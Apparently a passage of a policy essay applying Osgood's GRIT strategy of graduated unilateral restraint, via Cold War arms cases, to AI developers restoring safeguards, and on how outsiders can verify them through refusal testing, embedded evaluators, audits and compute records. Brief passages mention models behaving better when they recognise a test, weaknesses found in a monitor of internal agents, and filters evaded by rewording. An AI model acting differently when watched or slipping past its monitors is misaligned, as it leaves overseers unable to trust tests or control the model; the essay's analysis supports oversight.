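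Before his famous pledge, Kennedy had already tried one unilateral pause. On 26 January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks went on. He said that the United States was ready to resume at any time and had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The talks failed, and the United States went on to hold 47 tests that year. The January pause was a poor example of Osgood's method because Kennedy tied it to a specific result and combined it with a warning.

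He took a different approach on 10 June, in a graduation address at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War, which is close to Osgood's advice to announce a complete change of policy at the start. Kennedy (1963) then announced that he, Khrushchev and Macmillan had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a test ban, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not do so either. The main steps over the next ten months were these:

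| Date | Step | Cost to the side taking it | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | The United States pledges not to be first to test in the atmosphere | Little, since its last atmospheric series had ended in November 1962 | Yes, from fallout and other traces |
| 15 June | The Soviet Union orders a halt to production of strategic bombers | Probably little, since missiles were taking over their role | Only slowly, by counting aircraft |
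| 20 June | Both agree to install a hotline | Almost nothing | Yes, each side runs one end |
| 5 August | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the test ban treaty | An end to all tests except underground ones | Yes, without inspectors |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves the sale of about $250 million of wheat | No money, but some political trouble at home | Yes, from the shipments |
| 17 October | Both support a United Nations resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | Little, since neither had any there | Launches yes, their contents no |
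| 20 April 1964 | Both announce cuts in producing material for bombs | Little for the United States, which had plenty | Hardly at all |

The Soviet Union held no nuclear tests in 1963, so its pause was already more than five months old by the time of the speech in June. Some accounts make this first exchange look neater than it was. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, writes that the Soviet Union also paused its testing after the speech. In effect, each side was promising to continue what it was already doing. By number of explosions, the Soviet Union showed more restraint than the United States that year.

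The Soviet Union also made a smaller response that may be more telling. According to Bunn, it stopped jamming Voice of America so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. This involved no weapons, but a government that depended on fear of the United States was letting its people hear an American president talk about peace, and anyone with a radio or a newspaper could confirm it.

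The most substantial step was the treaty, which the three governments initialled on 25 July after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. They agreed quickly because they left out underground tests, which needed inspectors. Instruments outside a country can detect an atmospheric explosion from its debris and sound, so the difference between three inspections and five no longer mattered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had wanted to test in all environments, accepted the treaty on conditions that included better monitoring. The United States also set up a programme to stay ready for atmospheric tests, which gave it the retained capacity it had lacked in 1961. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

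The later steps depended more on trust. The two governments consulted each other informally before announcing them, but they did not negotiate the details or verify the results. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". Bunn lists cuts in the production of bomb material, reductions in military spending and modest withdrawals of troops from the front line in Central Europe. In April 1964 President Johnson announced that the United States would cut its production of plutonium by 20% in all and of enriched uranium by 40%. Khrushchev announced the same day that the Soviet Union would stop building two plutonium reactors.

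### Etzioni's "Kennedy Experiment"

In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), Etzioni studied these months as a trial of gradualism, the strategy he had proposed. He found that the Soviet Union reciprocated American concessions and then began making its own offers, although critics of unilateral gestures had warned that it would take the concessions and give nothing back.

The process still stalled that autumn. Clinton St. Quarterly quotes Etzioni's three reasons: the administration thought Western hopes were too high, allies, above all West Germany, were objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet offers added to the difficulty because Washington would spoil the new mood if it ignored them and risk losing control of the pace if it answered.

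Osgood's rules cover what the initiator should do if the other side doesn't respond, but not what it should do if the other side reciprocates more than it wants. An AI developer could face the same problem. If it restored a filter and a rival responded by proposing that both delay their next models by three months, the developer would have to accept a much larger step than it had planned or look insincere.

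Etzioni may have dated the end of the experiment too early. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), an earlier piece by Bunn, says he missed the steps taken under Johnson. The April 1964 cuts came five months after Kennedy's assassination, so the exchange had slowed but not ended. But it depended heavily on Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, 16 months after the speech.

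### What else brought the two sides together

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the treaty might never have happened without that shock and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the expense of the arms race. Wenger and Suri see a longer process, in which leaders on both sides gradually accepted that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and looked for a way to live with it. Both explanations help explain why the two governments wanted calmer relations, but neither accounts for the timing. Talks failed again in the months after the crisis, and until late spring 1963 Khrushchev kept rejecting a ban that exempted underground tests.

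The quarrel between the Soviet Union and China fits the timing better. Khrushchev's government was holding hostile talks with a Chinese delegation at about the same time as the test ban negotiations. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Kennedy wanted it partly to hold back the Chinese bomb. To that extent, the superpowers cooperated because of China rather than because they trusted each other more. But their common interest was limited. Khrushchev did not respond to American hints about joint action against the Chinese programme, and he argued that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons.

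The exemption for underground tests also made the treaty easy to accept. From 1964 to 1968 the United States held between 38 and 56 tests a year, more each year than in 1957. The three governments gave up spreading fallout, a large gain for public health, but kept developing weapons. Accepting the exemption was still something of a Soviet concession. According to the Hoover Institution, Moscow had resisted it partly because it thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage underground.

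Both sides had also just tested heavily. The Soviet Union had carried out 138 tests in the 16 months before 1963, so it presumably had less to gain from another atmospheric series than it had in 1961. The payoffs may have moved from a prisoner's dilemma towards an assurance game before Kennedy spoke. This is inference, but it would explain why Khrushchev rejected an atmospheric ban in September 1961 and accepted one less than two years later.

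The most plausible effect of Kennedy's speech was Khrushchev's change of mind about a limited test ban. The United States had suggested one without success in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev publicly supported the idea on 2 July 1963, three weeks after the speech. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that on 26 July he told Harriman it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Praise at the end of a successful negotiation is weak evidence, but Soviet newspapers had printed the speech well before the negotiations succeeded. The speech did not cause the Moscow talks, which Kennedy announced in it, or the Soviet pause in testing. It contributed little to the hotline, since Moscow had accepted the idea in April.

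Even here, the speech deserves only part of the credit, because Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had already been exchanging secret messages. It probably brought about an agreement sooner, perhaps by months, but both governments already had reasons to want one. The speech deserves more credit for the exchange of small steps that followed, which no treaty required, though most of them required little sacrifice. The effect of the pledge cannot be separated from that of the rest of the speech. The rest may well have mattered more, since the pledge changed nothing that either side was doing at the time.

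### Whether Kennedy was following Osgood

Bunn wrote in 2013 that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, and in 2023 that the initiative drew on Osgood's ideas. He gives no evidence for either claim. But Clinton St. Quarterly reported in 1987 that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not heard of GRIT until quite recently, and that he said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech.

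Bundy's testimony doesn't rule out that Kennedy or one of his speechwriters had read Osgood. Osgood's ideas were circulating in Washington by 1962, when Republicans attacked the book of essays he had contributed to. But according to American University's *Norman Cousins*, Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen wrote the speech using language from a draft by Cousins, a magazine editor who had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. If GRIT had been the administration's plan, Bundy, as national security adviser, would almost certainly have known the name.

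The June initiative is therefore better evidence about steps like Osgood's than about his whole strategy. Kennedy announced his step publicly, explained the change of attitude behind it and kept his forces intact. But his pledge held only as long as no other country tested, whereas Osgood wanted the initiator to continue even if the other side did not reciprocate. And if Bundy was right that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech, his administration had no next step ready when the Soviet Union began making offers.

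## Later unilateral arms restraint, 1969 to 1992: answered, ignored and cheated

The exchange of 1963 is a single case, and both governments had other reasons to want it. Four later examples of unilateral restraint had very different results. After President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then secretly broke it. When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985, the United States kept testing. His troop cuts in 1988 drew a slow but real response. President George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 drew a fast response, though American officials later said that Russia had not done everything it promised.

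### Biological weapons: a treaty and a secret programme

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. The following February he did the same for toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and by 1973 the army had destroyed the stocks. Nixon set no condition, though he supported a British proposal for a treaty.

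The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons, which act slowly and unpredictably, added much to a nuclear arsenal. They also feared that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could therefore gain from the step whatever the Soviet Union did, which kept the risk low but also made the step a weak signal of goodwill.

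For more than a year, the Soviet Union insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons. In March 1971, 16 months after Nixon's announcement, it accepted a separate ban, and governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

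Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. Together with military laboratories, it eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when scientists began to defect in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union signed.

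Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory from outside, so the Americans could not easily prove that they had stopped or find out that the Soviet Union had not. An AI developer that says it has abandoned a dangerous line of research asks its rivals to accept a claim that is similarly hard to verify.

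The models of step size assume that each side sees how the other responds. In this case the United States did not see that the Soviet Union was keeping the weapons, so it had no reason to stop the exchange, and the Soviet Union could still gain the political benefits of appearing to reciprocate. US nuclear forces limited the damage from the cheating.

### The nuclear test halt that Washington did not join

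On 29 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that Soviet nuclear tests would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined it. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the halt anyway. *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* (Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, 1993) lists extensions in February, March, May and August 1986. The March extension was to last until the next American test, but Gorbachev extended the halt again after the United States tested in April.

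Gorbachev kept up the Soviet halt in nuclear testing even as the United States went on testing, which was the persistence Osgood recommended. By the Arms Control Association's count, the Soviet Union went from ten tests in 1985 to none in 1986, while the United States went from 17 to 14. But Gorbachev asked specifically for an American halt, whereas Osgood would have let the United States choose how to reciprocate. Schneider and colleagues note that the political scientist Alexander George thought the offer too conditional to count as GRIT.

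Verification was less of an obstacle than in the test ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismometers abroad could detect all but small explosions. In February 1986 Gorbachev said he was ready to accept on-site inspection of a test ban. In July a private group of American scientists installed instruments near the main Soviet test site.

The Reagan administration made its own gesture on the day of Gorbachev's announcement by inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American nuclear explosion. But it refused to stop testing because it wanted to develop new warheads and check that the old ones worked. *Gorbachev's arms control moves*, an article from the period, points out that the United States also tested an anti-satellite weapon while the Soviet Union was holding back from such tests. In December 1986 the Soviet government said it would resume nuclear testing after the first American test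 of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February after a halt of almost 19 months.

In a situation like this, which game theorists call deadlock, one side prefers mutual competition to mutual restraint. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, review work showing that repeated play and reciprocity don't help in deadlock, because that side has nothing to gain from cooperating. Suppose a rival AI developer gets a payoff of 4 when both developers leave a safeguard off and 2 when both restore it. The rival would refuse to match a conciliatory step even if it were certain the step was sincere. The other developer could change the rival's mind only by linking the safeguard to something else the rival wanted.

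A government can also contain people who disagree. The Soviet Union had promised in 1983 not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and Gorbachev asked the United States to match the Soviet halt in testing them. The administration replied with a test in 1985. The next year, though, Congress cut off the money for American tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union also held back. According to Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, Congress kept this up in one form or another until 1995. (This is George Bunn, a former arms negotiator, and not the Bunn who wrote about Kennedy's speech.)

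Congress eventually answered a Soviet halt to nuclear tests as well. Gorbachev announced a new one-year halt in October 1991, and Yeltsin extended it. In October 1992 Congress passed a law that allowed only a few more American tests, for safety and reliability, and required them to end by September 1996 unless another country tested after that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to pay for the remaining tests, and the United States has held none since 1992. Gorbachev had taken nearly the same step before, but this time the Cold War was over and fewer Americans saw a need for new warheads.

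### The troop cuts of December 1988

In a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. It would withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and reduce its forces there by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. He set no conditions and asked for nothing specific, but suggested that other countries follow the Soviet example.

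Bunn and Holloway report that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe went further than anything NATO had proposed in the previous 14 years of talks. They also addressed the threat that worried NATO most, a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that this danger would practically disappear if the Soviet Union carried out the cuts. Tanks are hard to hide from satellites, so NATO could check most of the cuts itself.

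More steps followed before NATO had promised anything. The Soviet Union's allies reduced their own forces, and the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on its military that NATO had wanted for years. It also agreed to remove far more tanks and artillery than NATO would.

NATO made its first substantial response in May 1989, more than five months after the speech, by offering to limit combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss. It later gave up a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany. In July 1990 it announced a review of its policies on forward defense and the early use of nuclear weapons, both of which the Soviet Union considered threatening. A treaty signed that November made the cuts in conventional forces legally binding and allowed inspections.

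By then, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, so the treaty can't be credited to Gorbachev's speech alone. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) accepts that GRIT helped end the military conflict, but objects that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Bunn and Holloway still rank the long-term results of the troop cuts above those of every other unilateral measure they studied. They think Gorbachev was clearly following a GRIT strategy, but Schneider and colleagues quote an observer who saw his defence policy emerging piece by piece, without a master plan.

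The slow response hurt Gorbachev politically at home. Senior officers complained that NATO had given too little and wouldn't discuss its navies, where it was furthest ahead. Many of the conservatives who thought he had given away too much supported the coup against him in August 1991. A chief executive who restores a safeguard and gets a late, partial answer from a rival could face similar but milder opposition from the board.

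Khrushchev had tried something similar and failed. Between 1953 and 1961 he cut Soviet forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration called the cuts propaganda, forced on him by a weak economy, and did not respond cooperatively. Gorbachev's economy was weak too, so economic weakness can't explain the difference. Bunn and Holloway point out that Khrushchev kept boasting about his missiles and telling the West that communism would bury it. This fits Osgood's warning against mixing threats and promises.

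### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 and 1992

After the coup failed, the Soviet Union began to break up, and new governments might seize the thousands of nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles spread across its republics. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would bring home nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons based abroad, leaving a few hundred bombs in Europe, and remove such weapons from surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others. He also took long-range bombers off alert, along with missiles that a recent treaty already required the United States to scrap.

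Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make his steps depend on it. He could order the withdrawal himself, whereas a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval. He could also have sent the weapons back if the Soviet response had disappointed him. The United States gave up little military advantage, because few people still expected a tank battle in Germany.

Gorbachev replied eight days later and went further. He promised to move short-range weapons from ships and outlying bases to central storage, which would involve more than 10,000 weapons. He also took about 500 long-range missiles off alert. In January 1992 Bush announced more cuts, mainly to new long-range weapons. Yeltsin answered the next day with new promises, including to destroy half of Russia's nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and a third of those for short-range weapons at sea. By May Russia had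 removed the short-range weapons from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush said that the American withdrawal was complete. Matthew Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions in history.

This was an easy test for unilateral restraint because the two governments agreed on so much. Both wanted the weapons out of the republics, and the Soviet Union had begun moving them before Bush spoke. As early as January 1988, it had also suggested removing short-range nuclear weapons from Europe. The payoffs look like those of an assurance game in which each side was already fairly confident that the other would cooperate.

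Nobody inspected how these measures were carried out. The new governments knew whether weapons had left their territory, but no outsider could count the warheads that Russia destroyed. Bunn and Holloway wrote in 1998 that talks had not yet produced a full agreement on verifying the destruction, and warned that the lack of one might make similar measures harder to accept in future. In 2004 an American official said publicly that Russia had not kept all its promises about land-based weapons. Russia replied that the measures had been acts of goodwill, not obligations. The State Department repeated the accusation in later reports.

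Yeltsin's promises were also hard to check because he gave fractions, such as half, without saying how many warheads there were in total. An AI developer that promises a fifth of its computing to safety without publishing the total gives its rivals the same problem.

### Testing GRIT on forty years of events

Case studies can't show what would have happened without the conciliatory step. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) therefore used statistics to study relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. It relied on events data, which researchers compile from news reports. Each public act by one country towards another, such as a trade deal or a border clash, gets a score for how cooperative or hostile it was. A country's net cooperation in each period is its cooperative scores minus its hostile ones.

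Their method, vector autoregression, predicts how each country will treat each of the other two from how all three have recently treated one another. It uses six equations, one for each country's behavior toward each of the others. The equations can show whether a government is answering a rival or only repeating its own past behavior.

The governments both followed routine and reciprocated. Crescenzi and colleagues summarise the results as showing that cooperation tended to bring cooperation, and that none of the three governments became friendlier after hostile treatment. In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman described this mixture as fairly stable. The one effect they found involving all three countries was that hostility between the Soviet Union and China rose when the two got on better with the United States. Two AI developers that grow closer could similarly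 alarm a third.

Goldstein and Freeman then used their equations to simulate different strategies. According to Schneider and colleagues, the most effective was a version of GRIT in which the initiator steadily increased its cooperation. An extended version also produced a trend towards cooperation for as long as the initiator kept taking steps. Bunn and Holloway conclude from the statistical studies that GRIT works much better than tit-for-tat, because a single gesture without a request is too little to overcome a rival's bureaucratic inertia.

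A small invented example shows why persistence does so well in such a simulation. Suppose a rival's cooperation each month is half of its own cooperation in the previous month plus a fifth of what it received then. The initiator can do one of three things:

- Make a single gesture worth 10. The rival returns 2, then 1, then 0.5, for a total of 4.
- Make the same gesture and then copy whatever the rival does. The total rises to about 6.7, but the exchange still dies out, because the rival returns less than it receives.
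- Give 10 every month. The rival returns 2, then 3, then 3.5, and settles at 4 a month.

The initiator that persists gets more in three months than the one that copies ever gets. However, it gives 10 a month and gets 4 back, so whether persistence is worthwhile depends on how it values what it gives and what it gets. The example also assumes that the rival's habits are fixed, whereas a real rival may notice that the steps keep coming and stop answering them. Goldstein and Freeman's equations describe decades in which governments rarely kept up a unilateral strategy for long, so they are a doubtful guide to how a rival would treat a government that did.

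A weak response may still be enough to sustain cooperation. Goldstein (1995), in *Great-Power Cooperation under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, built a model on the same findings and concluded that partial reciprocity is surprisingly effective at creating the conditions for cooperation. Crescenzi and colleagues explain that this holds for governments that care about the future, but that it takes a stronger response to deter cheating by a government that expects to lose power soon. The same may be true of a company that is running out of money.

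Crescenzi and colleagues report, however, that Rajmaira and Ward (1990) studied the same three countries and found no short-term reciprocity. Each government mostly followed its own past behaviour, and relations returned to a long-run level after any disturbance. If they are right, the effect of one conciliatory step would soon fade, and only a lasting change of policy would matter. A more recent study, *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale*, found reciprocity between many pairs of countries, but this supports matching in general, not GRIT in particular.

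Schneider and colleagues tested Gorbachev's policy using monthly data from 1948 to 1989. Soviet behaviour towards the United States became more cooperative as soon as he took power in March 1985, and stayed so. It did not improve further in the months when he made his main arms proposals. The test can't show whether those proposals made the United States more cooperative, which is the effect GRIT is meant to have, because it measured Soviet cooperation.

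The data are also rough. Schneider and colleagues compared two widely used collections of events for 1979 to 1989 and found that their monthly scores correlated at only 0.52 for Soviet behaviour and 0.61 for American behaviour. Collections that agree this weakly would be of little use for detecting small changes in either country's behaviour.

In a 1987 review, Patchen advised combining reciprocity with unilateral initiatives. Laboratory experiments and studies of relations between countries both supported this advice. Their agreement strengthens the case somewhat, because experiments on students and studies of governments have very different weaknesses. The review came too early to cover Gorbachev's troop cuts or the exchange of 1991.

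### When the other side answered

The cases people remember as GRIT tend to be the ones that worked. Bidgood and Matthew Bunn both name Kennedy and Bush as presidents who used it. Even Bunn and Holloway, whose survey of unilateral restraint includes Khrushchev's unanswered troop cuts, leave out Gorbachev's 1985 nuclear test halt. A success rate based on these lists would be too high.

Their survey also suggests that GRIT was not the usual route to success. Of the nine main measures they examine, they class three as GRIT: Khrushchev's troop cuts, Gorbachev's troop cuts and Bush's withdrawals. The protection of spy satellites came from tit-for-tat. The other five used what they call conditional reciprocity, in which a government offers to act only if its rival takes a specified step in return. Leaders find this easier to defend at home, and private talks beforehand reduce the risk of a refusal.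 Bunn and Holloway think conditional reciprocity does less than GRIT to change how the rival sees the initiator.

The table compares the four cases on the conditions that seem most likely to have mattered.

| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear test halt, 1985 | Troop cuts, 1988 | Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Treaty, then secret cheating | No American halt | Slow, partial answer, then a treaty | Large answer in eight days, later disputes |
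| **Did the rival want similar restraint?** | No, as its secret programme showed | No | Mostly | Yes |
| **Did the step meet a demand or fear of the rival's?** | Partly, since it also wanted chemical weapons banned | Not one the administration cared much about | Yes, the fear of a surprise attack | Yes, it had proposed removing such weapons |
| **Had relations already improved?** | Only slightly | No | Yes | Yes |
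| **Could the rival check the step?** | No | Yes, except for small tests | Yes | Removal partly, destruction no |

The first three conditions were present in both successes and largely missing from both failures. Being able to check a step did not ensure that the other side would answer it, since the United States could see that Soviet tests had stopped and still kept testing. A quick answer was also possible without checks, as in 1991, but their absence allowed the Soviet Union to cheat on biological weapons for two decades.

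Four cases can't show which condition mattered most, especially since the two successes came less than three years apart and involved the same Soviet leader. The two Soviet test halts are easier to compare because the step was nearly the same in both. They suggest that what the rival wants matters more than how well the initiator designs the step. In both successes, relations had improved a good deal before the initiator acted, whereas Osgood hoped that a good enough series of steps would itself change what a rival wants.

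## Confirming that a rival has restored a safeguard

A developer following GRIT bases the size of each step on how its rival responded to the last one, so it needs to know whether the rival really restored a safeguard. It may give up on a willing partner if it overlooks a real restoration, and believing a false claim leads it to take a larger step for a rival that has restored nothing. The United States faced the second problem for two decades while the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons.

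AI safeguards are much harder to check from outside than atmospheric tests or tank divisions were, because they are mostly software and procedures. A company can switch off a filter without moving anything a satellite could photograph, and switch it back on before an inspector arrives. A count of missiles stays roughly right for months because missiles take time to build, but a check on a filter is only good for the day it is done. A restored filter can also be much weaker than the old one.

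A rival that has really restored a safeguard wants others to know, so it has reason to help the developer confirm it. The developer lacked this advantage when it was judging a rival's model before relaxing its own safeguards, because a careless company has no reason to help anyone measure its carelessness.

Osgood wanted steps to be easy to verify, but he also wanted the opponent to choose how to respond. For AI developers these aims conflict, because a rival may choose a response that outsiders cannot see, such as better security for its model weights.

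### What an outsider can see

| Safeguard | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework or pre-release test report | The text | Whether the company does what it wrote |
| Filters and refusals in a released model | The model's answers | Whether other customers get the same answers |
| Delayed release | That no new model has appeared | Whether the cause is restraint or a technical problem |
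| Security of model weights | Almost nothing | Who can copy the weights, and how easily |
| Monitoring of models that staff use | Almost nothing | Whether the monitoring covers every use |
| Slower training | Almost nothing until a model appears | What the company's chips are doing |

Published policies are the easiest evidence to read but the weakest. A rival that writes a filter back into its framework has promised to restore it, but may not have done so. Patell and Guest note that a promise of restraint is more credible from a side with a record of restraint, and developers that recently loosened their frameworks have damaged their records. Pre-release reports are stronger evidence because they contain results, but the company chooses the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise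 for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, but was giving her own views.

A filter on a released model is easier to check. The developer or a testing firm can send the rival's model several hundred dangerous requests and count the refusals. If the filter let through 1% of such requests, the chance of it blocking 300 random ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 straight refusals are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But attackers reword a request until something works, so a filter that passes this test may still fail against them. The rival may also recognise the tester's account and apply stricter safeguards to it than to other customers.

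Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model misses a lot. Some of the most serious risks may arise while staff are using a model internally, long before its release. Safety also depends heavily on how the company monitors the model and responds to bad behaviour. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound without relying on Apollo's authority.

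### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit such evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. He cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

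Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it said that Accenture would assess models and test safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

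Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Under earlier, weaker terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the risk report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it was published without redactions.

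METR released the results of a much deeper investigation on 5 November. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions and a list of what was missing, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

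Even so, METR's access let it find information that outsiders could not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version said that the overall speedup plausibly did exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

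METR's investigation also had limits that would matter to a rival. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A rival waiting for evidence that Anthropic had shifted computing to safety would have wanted that figure most. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. An estimate this imprecise could not confirm that a developer had kept a promise to slow its progress by a fifth.

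None of this work tested whether a company had restored a safeguard. An exercise at OpenAI came closer. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found several. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected production, but that METR has not verified this. A rival would have to treat the repairs as unconfirmed until someone checked them.

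A rival also has to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself discloses such ties. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of their models' output for free. One member of its team at Anthropic declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic pays Accenture, although Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

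GRIT only requires the evaluator to observe and report, so Gyges's point about authority matters less here than it would if the evaluator had to restrain the company. Anthropic could expel METR, but the expulsion would warn rivals, provided METR was free to tell them. The shortage of staff is harder to answer, since six people can't watch every safeguard at one company, let alone at five.

An evaluator that works inside several companies could apply the same test to each. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This was a single assessment over about a month, so the companies might still refuse a permanent evaluator.

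### Audits and computing records

An audit compares what a company does with a written standard, usually at fixed intervals. It can establish that a safeguard existed when the auditor looked, but a company that drops the safeguard the day after an annual audit has almost a year before the next one. If the written standard is the company's own framework, the company can weaken it and an auditor can still truthfully report full compliance. Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature for this reason, and wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about risks before anyone tries to certify safety.

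Auditors could measure a slowdown in training by tracking how companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing, including the type of work and the model involved, and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try to evade it.

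A measurement with a 6% error would be accurate enough to confirm the whole change from 66% to 20%, but perhaps not one small step. If the developer made the change in ten equal steps, each would be 4.6 percentage points, so the error could hide an entire step if it is a share of total computing. Small steps are safer to take but harder to verify, so an auditor may need to check after every third or fourth step.

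### What the law makes developers disclose

SB 53, the California law that requires published frameworks, has been in force since January 2026. It also requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

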